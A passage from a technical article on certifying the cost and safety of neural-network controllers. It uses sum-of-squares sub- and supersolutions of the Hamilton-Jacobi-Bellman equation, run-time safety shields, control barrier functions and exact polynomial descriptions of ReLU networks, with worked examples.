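where D is zero except near x = 0.8. It rises with slope 1.1 between 0.8 − κ² and 0.8, then falls back to zero with slope κ/2. The term κ(1 − t) raises the residual enough to make P a subsolution. But P has a local minimum at 0.8, so a state that starts at 1 stops there and costs 0.8, an excess of 0.43. With κ = 0.01, P is within 0.011 of V* everywhere, and a smaller κ shrinks this error without improving the controller. Smoothing the corners and approximating the result by a polynomial, as in the proof of the L1 theorem, preserves the trap.

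The slope of this P is badly wrong only on an interval of width κ², so even the average gradient error tends to zero. In a later version of their paper, Jones and Peet reach the same conclusion for every W^{1,p} norm with finite p. These norms average powers of the errors in the function and its derivatives. A method can converge in any of them and still produce poor controllers.

### A bound that includes the gradient

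Their positive result uses the W^{1,∞} error, which counts the largest gradient error. Suppose that U is closed and bounded, that f, c and g are Lipschitz in the state, and that |f| ≤ β(1 + |x|) for some constant β. No trajectory from x₀ can then go further from the origin than R = (1 + |x₀|)e^(βT) − 1. The controller π_J built from J satisfies

V^{π_J}(x₀,0) − V*(x₀,0) ≤ C‖J − V*‖, with C = 2 max{1, T, Tβ(1 + R)},

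where ‖·‖ is the W^{1,∞} norm over all times up to T and all states within R of the origin.

The proof treats J as the exact value function of a slightly different problem. Let E_J(x,t) be the smallest Bellman residual of J over all inputs. Subtract E_J from the running cost and replace the terminal cost by J(x,T). J then satisfies the HJB equation of the modified problem, and π_J is optimal for it. If |E_J| ≤ δ₁ and |g − J(·,T)| ≤ δ₂, the modification changes the cost of any trajectory by at most Tδ₁ + δ₂. This change affects both the trajectory of π_J and the truly optimal one, so the excess cost of π_J is at most

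2Tδ₁ + 2δ₂.

The last step bounds δ₁. The smallest residual of V* is zero, and replacing V* with J changes it by at most the error in the time derivative plus the gradient error times the speed |f|. The speed is at most β(1 + R). Substituting these bounds gives the constant C.

The running example has β = 1 and T = 1, so the constant is 4e ≈ 10.9 when x₀ = 1. No controller can finish above e or below 1/e, so the excess cost is at most e − 1/e ≈ 2.35. The theorem improves on this trivial bound only when the Sobolev error is below about 0.22.

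Controllers can do much better than the bound. Jones and Peet also tried adding the ripple ε²·sin(10⁶x) to V*. With ε² = 3 × 10⁻⁷, the ripple's slope reaches 0.3, and the theorem's bound on the excess cost is more than 3. But the slope of V* is at least 0.37 for positive x, so the ripple never changes the sign of that slope, and the resulting controller is exactly optimal.

The cost can also converge when the controller doesn't. In another of their examples, the dynamics are dx/dt = −x + u with |u| ≤ 1, and the value function is x²(T − t). Adding εx to the value function changes the chosen input at x = 0 from 0 to −1 for every positive ε. But for T = 1 and a start at x = 0, the excess cost is at most 2e²ε, which goes to zero with ε, because the input is wrong only very close to the origin.

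Errors in the value function's gradient do less harm when the input enters the dynamics linearly and the cost quadratically. For such problems, *Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2026) bounds the input error by a constant times the gradient error, wherever safety constraints do not alter the input. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* shows that, if V* is smooth, the resulting excess cost is exactly half the squared input error, weighted by the control penalty and integrated along the controller's own trajectories. With a running cost of ½u² and dx/dt = f(x) + u, a gradient error of 0.1 throughout one unit of time adds only 0.005 to the cost.

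### Kinks

At x = 0 and t = 0, the slope of V* in the running example drops by 2.35, from 2.72 to 0.37. A smooth J has only one slope there, so its gradient error on at least one side is at least half the drop, about 1.175. The ball in the theorem is centred on the origin, so it always contains this kink. Starting from x₀ = 1, the theorem therefore cannot give a bound below 10.9 × 1.175 ≈ 12.8 for a polynomial of any degree, which is well above the trivial bound of 2.35.

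However, the proof needs J to be accurate only at states that trajectories from x₀ can reach. For x₀ = 1, these states lie between 0.37 and 2.72. V* is smooth there, so polynomials can approximate both V* and its derivatives as closely as desired. If the reachable set touches the kink, the Sobolev bound is still worse than the trivial one.

The intermediate bound 2Tδ₁ + 2δ₂ is less sensitive to this kink. The speed |xu| is at most σ within a distance σ of zero, so a gradient error of 1.2 there changes the residual by at most 1.2σ. Smooth approximations can therefore make the residual as small as desired, even at the kink. This argument relies on the speed being zero at x = 0, so it does not apply to a system that crosses a kink at nonzero speed.

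The later version of Jones and Peet's theorem also allows the function J to have kinks. Its conditions cover semiconcave functions, which become concave after subtracting a suitable multiple of |x|², and semiconvex functions, which become convex after adding one. The conditions exclude certain saddles. The minimum of several smooth functions is semiconcave, and V* in the running example is the minimum of e^(t−1)x and e^(1−t)x. A single polynomial cannot reproduce such a kink, but the minimum of two polynomials can come close. Jones and Peet point out that an optimal trajectory can run along a kink for some time, so kinks matter even though they occupy no volume.

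### Why a uniform bound suffices in discrete time

Reinforcement learning has an older guarantee that requires no gradient. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, considered finitely many states and actions, discrete time steps, and payoffs discounted by a factor γ < 1 per step. If an approximate value function is within ε of the optimal one at every state, the controller that picks the best action according to it loses at most

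2γε/(1 − γ).

In discrete time, the controller compares the values of possible next states rather than the slopes of the value function. An error of ε in each of the two values compared can make it choose an action up to 2γε worse than the best one. The discounted sum of these losses over all steps is at most 2γε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.18 at γ = 0.9 and 1.98 at γ = 0.99.

This result is consistent with the continuous-time counterexample because the loss bound depends on γ. If the discount rate is 1 per unit of time and each step lasts h, then γ = e^(−h). The bound is about 19ε for h = 0.1 and 199ε for h = 0.01, and grows without limit as h shrinks. A controller with long steps compares values on either side of a narrow ripple, so the ripple affects the comparison only through its height. As the steps get shorter, the comparison approaches a derivative, which depends on the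 ripple's slope, and in the limit the height no longer bounds the loss.

Singh and Yee caution that the error ε is unknown without the optimal value function, though a computable one-step discrepancy bounds it. They also caution that a small loss does not guarantee success. When the only objective is to reach a goal, strong discounting can make a policy that never reaches it score almost as well as one that does.

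### From average error to peak error

An L1 bound implies a uniform bound if the error cannot change too quickly. Suppose V* − P changes by at most the distance moved, so that its Lipschitz constant is 1, and that it reaches a peak h inside the region. At a distance r from the peak it is then at least h − r. The smallest possible L1 error is the volume under a cone of height h whose base is an n-dimensional ball of radius h. If ω_n denotes the volume of the unit ball, the cone's volume is

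ω_n h^(n+1)/(n + 1).

In two dimensions, ω₂ = π, so an L1 error of 0.001 gives h³ = 0.003/π = 0.000955, and the peak can be at most 0.098. In 13 dimensions, ω₁₃ = 0.9106, so the same L1 error gives h¹⁴ = 14 × 0.001/0.9106 = 0.0154, and the peak can reach 0.74.

| Dimensions | Highest interior peak at L1 error 0.001 | L1 error needed to keep the peak below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.001 |
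| 6 | 0.39 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 13 | 0.74 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

When the L1 error is integrated over time as well as state, time counts as a dimension. A quadrotor has twelve state variables for position, orientation and their rates of change, and time makes thirteen. The smallest cube that contains the 13-dimensional cone has a volume of about 170, so the mean error over the cube is about 0.000006, while the peak error is 0.74.

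These figures assume that the whole cone fits inside the region. At a corner of a square only a quarter of it fits, and the peak can reach 0.16. A larger Lipschitz constant also allows higher peaks. The engineer can bound this constant from the problem data and the coefficients of P, and so compute a certified uniform error from a certified L1 error. This uniform error may be small enough to be useful in a few dimensions, but in 13 that would require an L1 error far smaller than any achieved so far in the numerical examples.

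### Policies that were not built from P

A policy trained on a reward does not follow the gradient of P, so the traps described above do not affect it. P is still a lower bound on the policy's cost, so a better controller could lower that cost by at most the policy's simulated cost minus P.

*How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* applies this comparison to a standard 118-node test model of a power grid after a severe loss of load. The lower bound comes from an easier problem in which the controller has extra, fictitious authority, not from sums of squares. A simple generator controller came within 2.8 per cent of the optimum when the random disturbances were equal across the grid. With unequal disturbances the gap was 39 per cent, but changing how the cost function weighted each generator's control effort reduced it to 1.2 per cent. A large gap can thus come from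 the formulation of the problem as much as from the controller. Sampling error weakens these guarantees because the estimated lower bound tends to be too high, which understates the gap, and the available confidence bound was too loose to be useful.

A proof that covers every starting state needs more than simulation. The cost identity gives, for a subsolution P and any policy π whose trajectories stay in Ω,

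V^π(x₀,0) − V*(x₀,0) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ H_P(x(t),π(x(t)),t) dt + g(x(T)) − P(x(T),T),

where x(t) is the trajectory that π itself produces. If the residual is at most η along this trajectory and the final term is at most θ, the excess cost is at most Tη + θ. One therefore has to bound the residual wherever the policy may go, a task for which some researchers use neural-network verifiers.

Suppose a trained policy in the running example settles on u = −0.9 for positive x instead of the optimal −1. From x₀ = 1 its cost is e^(−0.9) = 0.407, which is 0.039 above the optimum. Let P = x(1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6) with s = 1 − t, so that P equals g at the final time. The residual along the trajectory is largest at the start, where it is 0.2, so its maximum bounds the excess cost by 0.2. Integrating the residual gives a tighter bound of 0.073. This is 0.035 more than the true excess, and the difference equals the error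 of P at the starting state.

Reinforcement learning uses a closely related formula to compare two policies. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) expresses the difference between their values as an integral along the new policy's trajectories, with the old policy's value function in place of P. *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) weights the same kind of difference by the discounted time the new policy spends at each state. *Kernel-Based LMI Approaches to Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equation and Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026) also integrates a residual bound along the closed-loop trajectory, and needs a separate argument to relate its approximation to V*. In each case, accuracy at states the policy never visits does not affect the result.

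### When an average bound on the residual is enough

Bounding the residual at every reachable state can be difficult, and an average bound is easier to obtain. It carries over to the policy if trajectories from different starting states do not crowd together too much. Kunisch and Vásquez-Varas (2023), in *Smooth approximation of feedback laws for infinite horizon control problems*, proved a precise version. Suppose the closed loop compresses volume at a rate of at most K, so that a small cloud of states keeps at least a fraction e^(−Kt) of its volume after time t. For any nonnegative continuous function φ of the state, the integral of φ along trajectories, summed over all starting states, is then at most

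((e^(KT) − 1)/K) ∫φ(x) dx.

The factor in front bounds how densely the trajectories can cover any part of the region. If φ bounds the residual under π at every time, a small integral of φ and a moderate factor together imply that the residual contributes little to the mean excess cost. If the residual varies with time, one can use the factor e^(KT) and integrate over time as well. The terminal error g − P needs a similar average bound.

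In the running example with u = −1 and x > 0, K is 1 and the factor is 1.72. Compression adds up across dimensions, so if each of 13 state variables decays at rate 1, K is 13 and the factor is about 34,000. A stabilising controller is supposed to bring many different states to the same place, so good control makes the factor large. For a neural policy, K also depends on how sharply the network's output changes with the state.

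Kunisch and Vásquez-Varas applied their bound to value functions with kinks. For infinite-horizon problems with an input that enters linearly and a quadratic input cost, they smoothed V* by local averaging and derived a controller from the result. If V* is semiconcave and a Lyapunov-like function keeps the trajectories in the region, the excess cost, averaged over starting states, tends to zero as the smoothing radius shrinks. A semiconcave kink is shaped like the ridge of a roof, and the controller drives trajectories apart there, so smoothing the kink doesn't increase the compression. The L1 theorem doesn't similarly restrict the shape of P. P may have a narrow dip that curves sharply upwards at its bottom, where a controller that follows ∇P collects trajectories.

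### Training changes which states matter

A bound averaged over Λ describes a policy well only if the policy's trajectories spend their time across Λ in roughly the proportions used to weight the average. Suppose the residual is 1 on a thousandth of Λ and zero elsewhere, so its mean is 0.001. If a policy's trajectories spend a fifth of their time in that part, their mean residual is 0.2, which is 200 times the mean over Λ.

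One way training can produce such a concentration is by using P, or a learned estimate of the value function, to choose actions. The algorithm then favours states with low estimated values. Some of these states do have low values, but others are only underestimated. The more thoroughly the algorithm searches, the more likely it is to find the largest underestimates, and the subsolution with a trap at 0.8 is an extreme case.

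Training a policy only on simulated cost doesn't steer it toward states where P has large errors, but the policy may still concentrate there. Efficient controllers often operate at the system's limits or switch between two strategies. Value functions tend to have kinks where the best strategy changes, and polynomials fit kinks poorly. The strength of the effect depends on the system, and the engineer can measure it by recording which states the policy visits in simulation. The engineer can then use the recorded density as the weight w in the programme and solve for a new P that is accurate at those states. Further training changes the density, so the weight has to come from the final policy.

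## First answer: bound every controller at once, and override the learned one when needed

Retraining can undo a guarantee that depends on which states a policy visits. A bound that holds for every admissible controller remains valid when the engineer enlarges, retrains or replaces the network, because its proof uses no information about the network. Subsolutions already bound every controller's cost from below. A supersolution W bounds every controller's cost from above if it satisfies its inequalities for all inputs in U at every state the system can reach.

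### One upper bound for all controllers

*Relaxing The Hamilton Jacobi Bellman Equation To Construct Inner And Outer Bounds* (Jones and Peet, 2019) computes W and a subsolution P with one semidefinite programme, which minimises ∫(W − P) over the starting states. No controller appears in the search for W, so it is convex, like the search for P.

They also show that a polynomial W always exists when g is a polynomial and the set of reachable states is bounded. Let a be the largest value of c + ∇g·f over a ball containing these states, all inputs and all times. Then g(x) + a(T − t) is a supersolution, because a(T − t) is at least as large as any growth in cost over the remaining time.

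In the running example, a less wasteful choice for positive x, again with s = 1 − t, is

W = x(1 + s + s²/2 + s³/4).

W equals x at the final time. Its residual is largest at u = 1, where it is −xs²(1 − s)/4, so W is a supersolution for all inputs. From x₀ = 1, W gives an upper bound of 2.75, and the earlier subsolution x(1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6) gives a lower bound of 0.33. The exact limits are e ≈ 2.72 under u = 1 and 1/e ≈ 0.37 under u = −1, so both bounds are nearly tight.

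Yet these bounds can't distinguish a good controller from a bad one. A policy that holds u = −0.9 ends at 0.41, and one that holds u = 0.9 ends at 2.46. Constant inputs between −1 and 1 produce every final state from 0.37 to 2.72, so bounds that cover all controllers can't be narrower than that range. Jones and Peet computed W and P for this system at degree 4, with starting states between −2 and 2. The best and worst outcomes from x differ by 2.35|x|, so ∫(W − P) is at least 9.4 at any degree. Tightening the bounds requires knowing something about the network or restricting the control inputs it can apply.

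### Reachable sets and unsafe regions

The all-controller bound is useful when even the worst controller is acceptable. With zero running cost, the residual inequality means W never increases along any trajectory. In the example, W is also at least x at all times, so a state that starts at 1 can't exceed 2.75 before the final time.

W − 2.9 is a barrier certificate for the unsafe region x ≥ 3. It is at most −0.15 when the system starts between 0 and 1, is at least 0.1 wherever x ≥ 3, and never increases as the system runs. So no controller can drive the system from one of these starting states to x = 3 within one unit of time. The proof treats the network's output as an unknown disturbance that can take any value in U.

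The same reasoning bounds a reachable set from outside. If a function R is at most 1 on all starting states at time 0 and never increases under any input, then every state the system can reach at time T satisfies R(x,T) ≤ 1. To find such a function, Jones and Peet reverse time and consider which states can enter the starting set under the reversed system. A subsolution of this reversed problem becomes R when time is switched back to its original direction.

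A supersolution of the reversed problem gives an inner bound, a set of states that the system can certainly reach. Jones and Peet computed both bounds at degree 4 for the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two states and no input. If the system has an input, the inner bound can become far too small, because it includes only states that enter the starting set under every input of the reversed system. Safety proofs need the outer bound, which doesn't have this problem.

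### A backup controller and a switch

Most systems that need a controller can fail under a bad one. For example, some sequence of thrusts will crash any quadrotor, so no barrier certificate can cover all its inputs. An engineer can still avoid analysing the network by restricting what it may do while the system runs. This requires a set of safe states and a simple backup controller that provably keeps the system inside that set.

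In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) first fit a linear controller to a trained network's outputs along simulated trajectories, with a heavy penalty for unsafe states. They then use sum-of-squares optimisation to look for a polynomial barrier certificate E, whose value must never increase from one time step to the next under the linear controller.

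If the search fails, the method halves the range of starting states around a sampled state and tries again. It then fits further linear controllers for the starting states not yet covered. For a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches, two linear controllers with one degree-4 polynomial each were enough.

The run-time filter, which Zhu and colleagues call a shield, repeats four steps every 0.01 seconds:

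1. Read the state and the network's proposed input.
2. Use the model to predict the next state under that input.
3. If E is at most zero at the predicted state, apply the network's input.
4. Otherwise, apply the backup controller's input.

Either branch leads to a state where E ≤ 0, so a system that starts safe stays safe for as long as it follows the model. This argument depends on the network only through its current output.

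Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems with 2 to 18 variables, each in 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps. In seven systems, the networks never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the networks alone failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shield prevented all these failures.

| System | Variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Share of decisions | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
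| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 3.37% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 0.0013% | 9.65% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 0.036% | 5.62% |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 0.022% | 6.05% |
| Filtered oscillator | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 1.9% | 21.31% |

The shielded network also reached a steady state faster than the backup program alone in all 15 systems. For the cart and pole, it took 681 steps on average, compared with 1,913 for the program. This is a good reason to keep the network, but the comparison leaves out the unshielded network, so it doesn't show how much the overrides slow the network down. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) continues this work, using counterexamples to guide the search for shields.

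### Smaller corrections with control barrier functions

A shield of this kind switches abruptly from one controller to another. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a function h that is nonnegative on the safe set and for which, at every safe state, some input in U satisfies

∇h·f(x,u) ≥ −κh(x),

where κ is a positive constant. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but its permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as h does. A trajectory that obeys the inequality therefore never makes h negative.

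At each moment the filter takes the network's input π(x) and solves

minimise |u − π(x)|² over u in U, subject to ∇h·f(x,u) ≥ −κh(x).

If the input enters f linearly and U is a polytope, the constraints are linear in u and the problem is a quadratic programme small enough to solve while the system runs. The solution is π(x) when that input is permitted, and otherwise the nearest permitted input. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the standard guarantee that if h is valid under the input limits and meets some regularity conditions, the programme always has a solution and the state stays in the safe set. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a learned controller by Cheng and co-authors that adds a correction based on a control barrier function to the network's output.

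Suppose that x must stay at or below 2 in the running example. With h = 2 − x and κ = 1, the constraint for positive x is u ≤ (2 − x)/x. The largest permitted input is 0.25 at x = 1.6 and 0 at x = 2. The filter does not change a policy that holds u = −0.9. If a policy holds u = 0.9 from x₀ = 1, the filter starts reducing the input at x = 1.05, and the state ends at 1.63 instead of 2.46. With κ = 10, the filter would not act until x = 1.83.

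Filtering also improves the all-controller cost bound, because W now has to satisfy its inequality only for permitted inputs. For κ = 1 these satisfy xu ≤ 2 − x, and

W = 2 − (2 − x)(1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6)

is a supersolution for all of them. From x₀ = 1 it gives an upper bound of 1.67, where the unfiltered bound was 2.75. Once h is fixed, the permission constraint is one more polynomial inequality with its own multiplier, so the search for W remains convex. The bound still doesn't make a safe controller a good one, since the best possible cost is 0.37.

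### Finding a safe set under input limits

Choosing h is harder for systems with inertia. For example, a cart with acceleration between −1 and 1 must not pass a wall at position 0. If it reaches the wall at speed 1, it will pass it even under full braking. The distance to the wall is therefore not a control barrier function, and h must account for braking distance.

The definition requires that a suitable input exist at each safe state, whereas sum-of-squares conditions prove statements about all values of the variables. Dai and Permenter (2022), in *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints*, get round this by proving the contrapositive: wherever every input fails the inequality, the state lies outside the safe set. When the input enters f linearly and U is a polytope, every input fails exactly when all the corners u¹, …, uᵐ of U fail.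 It is then enough to find sum-of-squares polynomials μ₀, …, μₘ for which

(1 + μ₀)(β − h) + Σ μᵢ(∇h·f(x,uⁱ) + κh)

is itself a sum of squares, where β is a small negative constant. At a state where all corners fail, every term in the sum over i is at most zero, so h must be at most β.

For h = 2 − x and κ = 1 in the running example, the bracket for the corner u = −1 is x + 2 − x = 2. With β = −0.1, a multiplier of ½x² + 2 for that corner and zero for the others gives

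(x − 2.1) + 2(½x² + 2) = (x + ½)² + 1.65,

which completes the certificate. Checking a given h in this way is convex. Searching for h is not, because h multiplies the unknown μᵢ, so Dai and Permenter alternate between improving h and improving the multipliers. They need no polynomial backup controller, since the quadratic programme finds a suitable input at run time. In a simulation of a 13-state quadrotor with thrust limits, a stabilising controller alone let the aircraft sink below its height limit. Adding the barrier constraint kept it above.

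*Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small safe set and a backup controller that keeps the system inside it. The filter also accepts states outside the set if the backup controller can safely return the system to it within a fixed time. For the cart, the initial set contains resting positions at least 2.5 units from the wall. Allowing two seconds of full reverse acceleration reduces this distance to 0.5 units, although a cart at rest is safe at any distance. Sum-of-squares optimisation then finds a larger set and a polynomial controller that steers the system from it into the original set. With the larger set, the filter intervened later on both the cart and a four-state quadrotor model.

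Chun and colleagues tested their filter on constant inputs that push towards the limits, rather than on a learned policy. The filter checks the predicted trajectory only at finitely many points in time, which they assume are close enough together. For the quadrotor, the certificate uses a cubic in place of the sine function, so a proof for the original model would need to account for the difference.

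The quadratic programme can fail at run time. Its safety constraints may conflict with the actuator limits, leaving no solution. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives certificates that rule out this conflict over a region. A general solver may also stop without finding a solution that exists. For one safety constraint and separate limits on each of n inputs, *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) gives an exact test for whether a solution exists and a method that finds it after at most 2n breakpoints.

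### Conservatism and lost performance

A certified safe set usually leaves out some safe states, so the filter blocks some harmless inputs. In the oscillator tests by Zhu and colleagues, 26 per cent of the interventions were unnecessary. A higher polynomial degree helps but requires more computation. In a separate test on the pendulum, raising the degree of E from 4 to 8 cut the interventions from 40,542 to 30,787. For the self-driving car, it cut them by only 4 per cent, while the added running time rose from 7 to 27 per cent. At degree 8, the search for the eight-car platoon found nothing within two hours. *SafeSpace* (2026) instead combines the safe sets of several backup controllers.

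Overrides can also make a policy behave badly. A network trained without the filter may repeatedly produce the same unsafe input, as happened in the eight-car platoon. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) cites work showing that these filters can create stable resting points and cycles that the original controller did not have. For instance, a robot may stop safely in front of an obstacle but never finish its task, because the filter cancels every movement towards the goal behind the obstacle.

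*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) replies that the filter should be present during training. It considers discrete time steps and a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest set in which it can remain safe. Every safe policy passes through this filter unchanged, and every filtered policy is safe, so successful training with the filter approaches the return of the best safe policy.

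A polynomial filter is rarely perfect. If it keeps the system in a set C smaller than the full safe set, and intervenes only when an action would take the system out of C, the same argument shows that training can reach the best return available within C. The return lost is whatever safe behaviour outside C would have added. A control barrier function can reduce the return further, because it also limits how fast the state approaches the boundary.

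Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two tasks, with five random seeds each. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car reached a known safe state, such as a complete stop. Policies trained with this filter had no violations and earned at least as much reward as those trained without a filter. A second filter used a neural network to estimate which states were safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. Neither filter used polynomials, so the experiment supports training with a filter but doesn't show how much a sum-of-squares safe set would reduce reward.

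### Errors in the model and the measured state

The filter needs a model of the system, but not of the network. Suppose the true dynamics in the running example are dx/dt = xu + 0.3, while the filter with κ = 1 uses dx/dt = xu. If the network always pushes upwards, a state at the limit of 2 reaches 2.19 after one unit of time. A sensor that reads 0.1 too low lets x settle at 2.1 even when the model is exact.

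The filter can include known bounds on these errors. A disturbance of at most 0.3 changes the largest permitted input at x = 2 from 0 to −0.15, and a sensor error of at most 0.1 requires a limit of 1.9 instead of 2. Zhu and colleagues also include bounded disturbances in their certificates. Each margin makes the safe set smaller or the filter more restrictive, and when inputs are limited, a large enough margin may leave no valid filter.

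If the system changes, the engineer can compute a new certificate and keep the network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier, a network trained on the lighter one failed 77 times in 1,000 runs. Synthesising a new shield took 581 seconds, compared with at least 1,500 seconds to train a network of that size, and the shield prevented the failures by intervening 8,748 times. But the new shield depended on knowing the new mass. A filter that still used the old mass would have predicted the wrong next state, and its certificate would not have applied to the heavier pendulum.

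## Second answer: write the network as polynomial constraints

A run-time filter can make a badly trained network safe, but it gives only a loose bound on the network's cost. A tight upper bound requires a supersolution for the network itself, whose inequality contains π(x), which is not a polynomial. Sum-of-squares methods still apply because polynomial constraints can specify a non-polynomial function.

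### An exact description of a ReLU network

A single ReLU unit has input z and output y = max(0,z). The output satisfies

y ≥ 0, y − z ≥ 0, y(y − z) = 0,

and no other number does. The equation leaves 0 and z as the only candidates, and the inequalities rule out the smaller one. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang used these conditions in 2018 to certify that classifiers resist adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to mislead them. Korda (2022), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses the same conditions for networks that control a dynamical system.

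In a larger network, each neuron's output becomes a new variable. The input to a neuron is a weighted sum of the previous layer's variables plus a constant, so the conditions are still polynomials of degree at most two. For any state x, the only neuron values that satisfy all the conditions are those the network computes, so the description is exact. The control input u is a weighted sum of the last layer's values. A network with 100 neurons adds 100 variables and 300 conditions.

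### A two-neuron policy

In the running example, dx/dt = xu with terminal cost x at time 1, consider the policy

u = y₂ − y₁, with y₁ = max(0,x) and y₂ = max(0,x − 1).

It does nothing for negative x, sets u = −x between 0 and 1, and holds u = −1 above 1. To bound its cost from above, the solver has to

minimise ∫₀¹ ∫_Λ W(x,t) dx dt

subject to

W(x,1) − x = k₀ + s₀h_Ω,

−∂W/∂t − (∂W/∂x)·x(y₂ − y₁) = k₁ + s₁h_Ω + s₂t(1 − t) + s₃(R² − y₁² − y₂²)
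 + a₁y₁ + a₂y₂ + b₁(y₁ − x) + b₂(y₂ − x + 1)
 + p₁y₁(y₁ − x) + p₂y₂(y₂ − x + 1).

Here k₀ and s₀ are sums of squares in x, and the other k and s terms, along with a and b, are sums of squares in x, t, y₁ and y₂. The multipliers p₁ and p₂ can be any polynomials because they multiply expressions that equal zero. The number R is large enough that y₁² + y₂² ≤ R² throughout Ω.

As with a fixed polynomial controller, the unknown coefficients of W never multiply other unknowns, so the problem is a semidefinite programme. Reversing the signs and maximising gives a lower bound on V^π in the same way. Computing V* is harder because, as *Model Predictive Bang-Bang Controller Synthesis via Approximate Value Functions* (2024) points out, imposing the HJB equation as an equality makes the feasible set non-convex. Fixing the policy removes the minimum over inputs and makes the equation linear.

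One solution is simple enough to check by hand:

W = ½(1 + t)x + ¼(1 − t).

It equals x at the final time. The rest of the proof depends on the quantity E = x(y₁ − y₂) − x + ¼, which satisfies

E = (y₁ − y₂ − ½)² + (1 + 2y₂)(y₁ − x) − y₁(y₁ − x) − y₂(y₂ − x + 1).

The first two terms are nonnegative and the last two are zero, so E ≥ 0. The residual of W, with its sign changed, is

½E + ⅛ + ½t·x(y₁ − y₂).

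The last term is also nonnegative, because u = y₂ − y₁ is never positive and is zero for negative x. W is therefore a supersolution. The proof uses the product y₂(y₁ − x) of two nonnegative constraints. The programme above does not include this product, but one can add such products to its constraints. Alternatively, since the residual is at most −⅛, Putinar's theorem guarantees a certificate without them on a bounded region, perhaps of higher degree.

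From x₀ = 1, W gives an upper bound of 0.75. The policy's true cost is 0.5, and the earlier bound for all controllers was 2.75.

Lower bounds on V^π are useful too, because they can prove that a policy is poor. For states between 0 and 1, the policy value is x/(1 + xs) with s = 1 − t. Stopping its power series after an even or odd number of terms gives a subsolution or a supersolution for the policy:

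P = x − x²s + x³s² − x⁴s³, W = P + x⁵s⁴.

Their closed-loop residuals are 4x⁵s³ and −5x⁶s⁴. From x₀ = 0.5, the policy's cost therefore lies between 0.3125 and 0.344, and ∫(W − P) over starting states from 0 to 0.5 is only 0.0005. The earlier supersolution for the controller u = −1 bounds that controller's cost from the same state by 0.1875, so the two-neuron policy is provably at least 0.125 worse than the optimum. A subsolution that covers all controllers cannot be used to prove this because it lies below V*.

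### Extending the L1 theorem to a fixed policy

The claim that polynomial bounds converge to the cost of a given ReLU policy is an inference from published theorems. Jones and Peet's theorem concerns V*, and Korda's results concern stability, so neither states it. The argument is short and follows Jones and Peet's proof, which smooths the value function, approximates it by a polynomial and shifts the result.

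The closed-loop dynamics are F(x) = f(x,π(x)), and the running cost is C(x,t) = c(x,π(x),t). A ReLU network's output changes at a bounded rate, so F and C are Lipschitz on bounded regions even though they have corners, and V^π is therefore Lipschitz too. Some trajectories that start in Ω but outside Λ may leave Ω. Altering the dynamics outside a slightly larger region keeps the value function well defined for those starting points without changing it on Λ. By Rademacher's theorem, V^π is differentiable almost everywhere, and its closed-loop residual is zero wherever it is differentiable.

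V^π can still have kinks. If dx/dt = u, the policy is u = −max(0,x) and the terminal cost is x, then V^π is e^(−s)x for positive x and x for negative x. Averaging V^π over a small radius σ removes such kinks. The new residual lies within

(L_V L_F + L_C)σ

of zero, where L_V, L_F and L_C are the Lipschitz constants of V^π, F and C. In the original proof the input stayed fixed during the averaging. Here it varies with the state, so L_F includes the steepness of the network. A steep network may need a smaller σ, and then a polynomial of higher degree to follow the less smooth result.

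The approximation and the shift carry over, but the shift is now used in both directions. Adding it to the approximation gives a strict supersolution and subtracting it gives a strict subsolution, both as close to V^π as desired.

It remains to certify the strict inequalities. They have to hold on the set of all points (x,t,y) where x lies in Ω, t lies between 0 and T, and y contains the neuron values at x. This set is bounded and closed, because the neuron values depend continuously on x. On it, u equals π(x), so the polynomial to be certified is strictly positive. An explicit bound on the neuron values, such as R² − |y|² ≥ 0, together with similar bounds on x and t, makes the boundedness evident in the sense that Putinar's theorem requires. The theorem then gives certificates of some finite degree. As in the original proof, the optimal polynomials do at least as well, so

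∫(W_d − V^π) → 0 and ∫(V^π − P_d) → 0.

The argument assumes that

- f, c and g are polynomials and the horizon is finite;
- the policy is fixed, and each of its activation functions is Lipschitz and has an exact polynomial description;
- Ω is bounded, and trajectories from Λ under this policy stay inside it;
- the solver finds the optimum of each programme.

The third assumption is weaker than Jones and Peet's, which covers trajectories under every input. A good controller may keep a system in a small region that the system would leave at once under a bad one. But someone has to prove that the trained policy keeps it there, usually with a barrier certificate or a Lyapunov function.

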